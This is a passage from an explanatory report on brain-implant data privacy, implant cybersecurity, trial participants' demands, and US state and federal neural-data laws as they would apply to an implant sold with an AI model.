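Yuste worried little about clinical uses, but The Record's *As scientists show they can read inner speech, brain implant ‘pioneers’ fight* gives reasons for more concern. HIPAA protects certain information in medical records but sometimes does not cover neural data from research. State consumer privacy laws do not cover clinical trials. Federal research rules leave most questions about data storage and sharing to ethics boards and participants' consent forms.

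Company privacy policies may not cover clinical trials. The *Privacy Policy* of Synchron, a competitor of Neuralink, excludes them and refers instead to the trials' protocols and consent forms. In a Neuralink trial, too, the consent form largely determines how long the company may keep a participant's recordings, who else may see them and whether the participant can have a copy.

In 2024, J. Galen Buckwalter, a quadriplegic Californian, received 384 electrodes in a study at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), some of them in a brain area involved in decisions and inner speech. He told The Record that his consent form gave Caltech "carte blanche" and that he could neither own nor access his data. Caltech said it was evaluating his concerns.

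Buckwalter wants more privacy, but he also wants to share his data. A professor at Arizona State University plans to train a language model on Buckwalter's writings and connect the resulting "clone" to his implants to study how his consciousness works. The project is a small, experimental version of the link between brain and AI that Musk promises. Buckwalter cannot take part without his recordings, which Caltech holds and he does not control, so a law that only made neural data harder to share would not help him.

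### Attacks on an implant

No attack on a user of an implanted BCI is publicly known, but it is reasonable to plan for one because other implants have had serious flaws. In 2017 the FDA approved a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States after finding that someone nearby could exploit weaknesses in the devices to send them unauthorised commands. The agency knew of no patients harmed this way.

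An attacker could try to steal neural data without intercepting the implant's radio. The user's phone or the company's servers may be easier targets, and a server could hold recordings from many people. An early experiment suggests that even poor recordings can leak private information. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed images to people wearing a consumer headset from Emotiv, the company that Girardi later sued. The wearers' brain responses reduced the uncertainty in guessing facts such as their bank or the area where they lived by roughly 15% to 40%. That is far from reading a secret directly, and the method depended on controlling what people saw, which an app linked to an AI could do all day.

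Someone could also tamper with the output. A cursor might click on something the user did not choose, or a speech decoder might produce words the user never intended. A person with no other way to speak would struggle to correct the error or prove that it was one. Tampering would be another possible cause of the crushed cup in Yuste and Goering's story, and would make it even harder to decide who was responsible.

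Unauthorised stimulation could do more direct harm. Neuralink's current trials use the device to read brain activity, so this risk would arrive with the vision implant, which would stimulate the brain. False flashes of light could disorient a user, and excessive stimulation can cause seizures. Fixed hardware limits on stimulation strength would reduce the danger because altered software could not override them. A two-way link to AI would need the same protection.

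Other defences are familiar from computers. The implant should accept commands and updates only from sources it can verify, encrypt what it sends, and let the user switch off the wireless connection. All this must run on the same limited power as the compression. The maker also needs a way to repair faulty software without surgery, but a malicious or careless update could reach every user at once. Musk's plan to implant 20,000 people a year by 2031, which The Record reported, would make such a failure much more serious.

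Since 2023, US law has required companies that apply to sell an internet-connected medical device to show the FDA how they will find and fix security flaws. They must also provide updates, list the device's software components and have procedures that give reasonable assurance of security. Neuralink would have to meet these requirements after LINK, if it applies to sell the implant. For trials, the FDA reviews risks to participants and recommends that companies submit information on cybersecurity.

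The rules address outsiders who break into a device, but they do little about a company that uses recordings in ways its customers have agreed to, which was the main issue in the Emotiv case. Even an implant that is secure against hackers can give its maker a detailed record of the user's brain activity.

### What trial participants want

Some people who have used these devices have now set out their own terms. Ian Burkhart, who was paralysed from the chest down in a diving accident, had 96 electrodes in his brain for seven and a half years. The implant let him move his arm again, but he lost that movement in 2021, when doctors had to remove the device because of an infection. In 2022 he co-founded the BCI Pioneers Coalition, a group of trial participants to which Buckwalter also belongs.

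The BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* appeared on 10 November 2026, after a year of online discussions between participants and two Canadian academics. Its recommendations cover 13 areas, from recruitment to care after a trial. The coalition wants people to be able to compare trials' data practices, financial protections and aftercare plans before they enrol. It also wants researchers and companies to work towards a binding code, because the current recommendations are voluntary.

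Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, lists as the main requests on data that researchers treat brain data as the participant's personal information and let participants see their data whenever they want. Nondisclosure agreements and publication embargoes should also not stop people from sharing the data with their own doctors. Granting these requests would resolve much of Buckwalter's complaint, though treating data as personal information is not the same as letting him own them.

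After a trial, the coalition wants researchers to maintain the devices for a reasonable period, give people plenty of time to prepare for removal and set aside money to support those who need it. It does not specify how long a reasonable period is, and MIT Technology Review noted that some of the guidelines are vague and reflect the views of a small group. Jennifer Chandler, a law professor at the University of Ottawa who worked on the guidelines, called them "version one".

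Healthy customers would need similar promises from a company that sold them an implant. If the company went out of business or stopped supporting an old model, they could lose security updates as well as the AI service they had paid for. They could stop using the device, but removing it would take another operation.

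## US neural-data laws and what they would mean for an implant sold to the public, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 the Neurorights Foundation published *Safeguarding Brain Data*, a review of what consumer neurotechnology companies allow themselves to do with customers' brain data. Genser, Damianos and Yuste (2024) compared international data protection standards with the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 companies whose products anyone could buy online. They also wrote to the companies, and 11 replied.

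"Safeguarding Brain Data", a 2024 Neurorights Foundation report on 30 consumer neurotechnology companies, concluded that 29 of them appeared to have access to customers' neural data without any meaningful limit. Only 13 companies mentioned neural data in their documents, and eight had policies that covered only the company's website. Fourteen gave customers a right to delete their data, and six mentioned encryption.

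The review examines companies' written policies rather than their conduct, and Genser and colleagues make no claims about what the companies intend. Some of their counts also treat a policy that doesn't rule out a practice as allowing it. Twenty policies allowed sharing with third parties in some circumstances, one ruled it out and nine were unclear, yet the review counts 29 companies as able to share. Two companies implied that they sold data, four said they did not, and 24 did not mention selling. The review is good evidence that customers could not find out what would happen to their recordings, but weak evidence that companies were selling them.

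The review came out the same month Colorado's governor signed the first state law, too late to have prompted it. That law goes back to about 2023, when Sean Pauzauskie, a neurologist who is now the Neurorights Foundation's medical director, approached the state representative Cathy Kipp at a meeting for her constituents. He told The Colorado Sun (2025) that her first words were "Who would be against people owning their own brain data?" According to the foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, which describes its work on the Colorado, California and Montana laws, only two legislators in those three states voted against them. The foundation had no part in Connecticut's law but says its earlier work in California influenced it.

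The campaign targeted headsets and other wearables, not Neuralink. Pauzauskie (2024) warned fellow neurologists about at least 30 unregulated consumer devices, mostly headsets and headbands, and contrasted them with FDA-approved devices. The 30-company review could not include Neuralink because its implant was not for sale. Most of the states' definitions are broad enough to include implants, but some of their conditions fit implants poorly.

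### Six state laws

Colorado, California, Connecticut and Delaware added neural data to the sensitive categories in their general consumer privacy laws. Montana extended its genetic privacy law instead, and Vermont wrote a list of rights. The definitions of neural data differ partly in whether they cover only the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) or also the peripheral nervous system (the nerves that connect the brain and spinal cord to the rest of the body).

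| Law | What it covers | When the special protection applies | What it provides | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB 24-1058 | Measured activity of either system that a device can process | Someone uses the data, or intends to, for identification | Express consent to collection; consent or an opt-out before disclosure; deletion | 7 August 2024 |
| California SB 1223 | Measured activity of either system, but nothing inferred from nonneural information | A business uses the data to infer a consumer's characteristics | A right to limit use, on top of ordinary rights to see, correct and delete data and opt out of its sale | 1 January 2025 |
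| Montana SB 163 | Activity of either system, but not physical effects such as breathing rate | The company sells genetic tests to consumers or handles genetic data | Express consent to collection; consent or an opt-out before disclosure; deletion | 1 October 2025 |
| Connecticut SB 1295 | Measured activity of the central nervous system only | A company covered by the privacy law processes the data | Consent | 1 July 2026 |
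| Vermont Act 101 | No definition | No condition stated | Six rights, with no penalties | 18 May 2026 |
| Delaware HB 380 | Neural data, and inferences that reveal sensitive information | The company handles enough Delaware consumers' data | Consent and a test of necessity; strict limits on sale | 1 January 2027 |

*All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) points out that a wristband reading the electrical activity of muscles may produce neural data under one state's law but not another's. An implant in the motor cortex does not raise this question, because it measures brain activity directly.

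The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) is closer to Yuste's five neurorights than the other laws are. It recognises rights to mental and neural data privacy, freedom of thought, and protection from unauthorised alterations in "mental functions critical to personality". This last right covers writing to the brain, which the consumer privacy laws barely address. But the act defines none of its terms, and a state advisory council on AI has until 15 January 2027 to propose definitions. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that the bill originally defined "brain-computer interface", required companies to delete data after a user withdrew consent, and let individuals sue. Legislators removed all these provisions. The act gives Vermonters no way to enforce their rights under it if an implant changes their personality.

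The Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* explains that, under Delaware's law, a company will need consent to process sensitive data, and the processing must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purposes it has disclosed. The company may sell such data only with clear notice and consent, and only if the sale is strictly necessary for something the customer has requested.

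Delaware's privacy law applies to companies that handle the data of at least 10,000 Delaware consumers, or 5,000 if they earn more than a fifth of their revenue from selling data. Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026) calls this the lowest threshold in the country. If Neuralink reached Musk's goal of 20,000 implants a year and Delaware got its share by population, about 60 Delaware residents would receive implants each year, far below the threshold. The law would cover the company only if it also handled data on thousands of other residents, such as visitors to its website.

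### California's decisions in September 2026

California added a workplace rule when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026, a month after it passed. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect employees' neural data or infer their emotional state, with a penalty of up to $500 per violation. Barnes & Thornburg, an employment law firm, notes that penalties could grow quickly if authorities count violations per employee or per use. The law takes effect in January 2027.

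California's AB 1883 would stop an employer from monitoring a worker's concentration through an implant, at least with an AI tool. It would exempt some work on aircraft, military and space products when a federal law or contract makes the surveillance reasonably necessary. It would not stop employers from preferring applicants who have an implant, which is the pressure that Yuste and Goering expected and which could come first in areas such as defence. An Illinois bill introduced in 2026, SB 2994, would go further by forbidding employers to make the use of neurotechnology a condition of employment or pay.

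Newsom also vetoed AB 1542, which would have banned businesses from selling or sharing consumers' sensitive personal information with third parties. Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales* quotes his objection that a "categorical ban" was "a step too far". Companies may therefore still sell Californians' neural data unless the customer opts out, a much looser rule than the 2017 proposal to restrict such sales as strictly as sales of organs. Newsom did sign SB 923, which, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026), extends the right to deletion to cover data a business collected about a consumer, not just data it collected from them.

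### The same recording from three users

Suppose that an implant makes identical recordings of motor-cortex activity in three Americans, and its maker stores the recordings in its cloud. One user is in a clinical trial, another is a patient who received the implant after FDA approval, and the third is a healthy buyer who uses it to talk to an AI model.

Like Buckwalter, the trial participant depends mainly on the consent form for protection, because state privacy laws do not apply and HIPAA may not either. The recording may also be used long after the trial. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose AI models that developers train on large collections of brain data. These kinds of data used to stay within tightly governed clinics and laboratories. If the consent form allowed it, the participant's recording could help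 train the decoder that the company later sells to healthy people.

HIPAA matters most to the patient. It binds hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle health data on their behalf, and state privacy laws generally exempt data that HIPAA covers. If the implant's maker processes the recording for the hospital, HIPAA should also apply to the maker. If the patient instead opens an account with the maker and sends it recordings through an app, those copies may fall outside HIPAA, which would leave the patient with much the same protection for them as the healthy buyer.

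For the healthy buyer, HIPAA might cover the clinic's record of the operation, but probably not the recordings in the maker's cloud. State law would have to protect those, and the result depends heavily on where the buyer lives:

- **Colorado** would probably not treat the recording as sensitive, because the maker uses it to work out what the buyer wants to say, not who the buyer is. Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, doubts that the identification test covers many consumer uses, if any. The position would change if the implant recognised its owner's brain activity in order to unlock itself. A convenience feature would then bring in protection that decoding the buyer's speech does not.
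- **California** would treat the recording as neural data, but the right to limit its use applies only if the company infers the buyer's characteristics. The maker could argue that decoding a word merely carries out a command. That argument would fail if it also used the signals to estimate whether the buyer was tired, anxious or interested in a product.
- **Montana** has a definition that even mentions improving human cognition, so it describes this implant better than any other state's. Yet the duties fall only on an "entity" that offers genetic tests to consumers or handles genetic data. Victory suggests that lawmakers may have carried this wording over from the older law by accident. An implant maker that never touches genetic data could escape. The Illinois bill shows how simple the repair is, because its definition adds companies that sell neurotechnology or use the data from it.
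- **Connecticut** has the narrowest definition of which nerves count, but for this buyer its law works better than the three above. The recording comes from the brain, and the company needs consent whether or not it identifies the buyer or infers anything about them.

Consent is a weak safeguard for someone who already has the implant. The device cannot work without recording, so a buyer who rejects new terms loses the benefit of the brain surgery. Delaware's necessity test helps, because consent alone does not justify collecting whatever data the company wants. But the company writes the list of purposes for collecting data, and that list could include training future AI models.

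The AI model creates another gap in these laws. The company that runs it may receive only the text decoded from the buyer's brain signals. A judge could treat that text as neural data because it came from a measurement of the brain, or as ordinary text because the buyer could have typed the same words. If the company inferred from months of conversation that the buyer was depressed or easily persuaded, it might learn more than the brain recording could show, without ever handling a brain signal.

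### What federal law adds

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, Antonopoulos writes that these can include how a company collects, uses and shares neural data. He also considers the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires some companies outside HIPAA to report breaches of health data, likely to apply. These powers are most useful when a company breaks a promise. It is harder to accuse a company of deception when its policy openly reserves broad rights over recordings, as many policies in the 30-company review did.

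The FDA decides whether a medical device is safe and effective enough to sell and reviews its cybersecurity, but it does not generally decide what the maker may learn from customers' data. If it approved an implant for paralysed people, the approval would not cover healthy people. Doctors may generally use an approved device for other purposes, although its maker may not promote those uses. Some healthy people might therefore get an implant before the FDA had judged whether the benefits to them justified the surgery.

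Senators introduced the MIND Act in September 2025 to examine gaps in the laws protecting neural data. According to CSIS's *When Thought Becomes Data*, the bill would require the FTC to report on what further powers the agency needs, what companies should do to protect neural data and where HIPAA falls short. The report would not itself restrict any company. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

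Congress could also weaken the states' neural-data laws. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. PYMNTS reports that the proposal made the campaign for neural-data laws more urgent, because AI finds the patterns that make brain recordings useful. Congress dropped the ban, but a similar one might cover laws on neural decoders, depending on its wording.

### Regulating the source or the use

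All six laws single out neural data or neurotechnology. Several critics would rather regulate what companies do with information about people's minds, whatever its source. Victory argues that a legal definition based on the nervous system is bound to be too broad or too narrow. A broad definition could turn every keystroke into sensitive data, because typing involves nerves, while a narrow one leaves out heart rate, breathing and speech, which together may reveal emotions just as accurately as a brain recording. He also worries that special laws encourage people to believe that devices can read minds.

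José M. Muñoz of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) that differing state definitions make it harder for laboratories to collect and share data. He thinks rules about use would protect people without halting research. He favors legal protection and contributed to a brief supporting Girardi against Emotiv. The legal scholar Daniel Solove also argues in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026) that protecting neural data alone is not enough. In *Beyond neural data* (2025), Pintarelli and Oxley call for protection from inferences about people's mental states across all technologies. Oxley runs the implant maker Synchron, which such a rule would suit because it would not single out implants, though this does not make the argument wrong.

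Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, offers the most detailed version. He imagines an employer who receives a score that labels a job applicant emotionally unstable. The score might come from a headset or from the applicant's old posts online, but the applicant faces the same decision either way. He would therefore apply the rules whenever technology produces a claim about an identifiable person's mental state and someone treats it as evidence. The claim need not be accurate, because someone can lose a job over a false score, and a company can use an accurate one to manipulate them.

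The source still matters in Horiuchi's scheme, where an invasive device brings extra duties, including limits on reusing data, an accessible way to pause, and plans for maintenance and removal. These are close to what the BCI Pioneers Coalition wants for trial participants. Using a mental-state score to decide about jobs, insurance or credit brings stricter duties still. He would presumptively prohibit a system that reads a person's state and acts on it to steer their body or important choices without their consent. That prohibition would cover an AI that adjusted its persuasion to the buyer's brain signals, a practice the state data laws hardly address. But the scheme has seven questions and three levels of duty, and he calls it a classification device untested in practice. Companies would have plenty of room to argue about which level applied to them.

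The Neurorights Foundation prefers a narrow definition of neural data, partly for political reasons. It says that all four states with neural-data laws by mid-2025 had considered covering inferences from other body sensors and rejected the idea. Each kind of sensor has its own industry ready to oppose regulation, while almost nobody votes against protecting brain data. The foundation also considers data from other sensors much less sensitive than neural data. In June 2025 the American Medical Association's House of Delegates adopted a definition limited to measurements of the nervous system and opposed adding inferences from other sensors, calling these a distinct category with "its own independent qualities and regulatory needs".

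A narrow law is easier to apply, because it is easier for a company to tell whether it is recording from a brain than whether its software is inferring a mental state. The claim about sensitivity is less convincing. Months of conversation with an AI could reveal far more about a person's feelings than a motor-cortex recording good enough to move a cursor. But the evidence for what text reveals is also modest. In one study that Horiuchi cites, language models' personality estimates from Facebook posts had an average correlation of only 0.29 with people's descriptions of themselves.

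Delaware's legislature has since weakened the political argument by passing a law that covers both neural data and sensitive inferences from other sources. It updated a general privacy law instead of writing one about brains. The neural-data rule would apply to the healthy buyer's recording in the implant maker's cloud, and the rule on inferences could apply if the AI company worked out from the buyer's words that they had a mental illness. An inference that the buyer was bored, trusting or easy to persuade might still fall outside the law, because it doesn't reveal anything on Delaware's list of sensitive categories.
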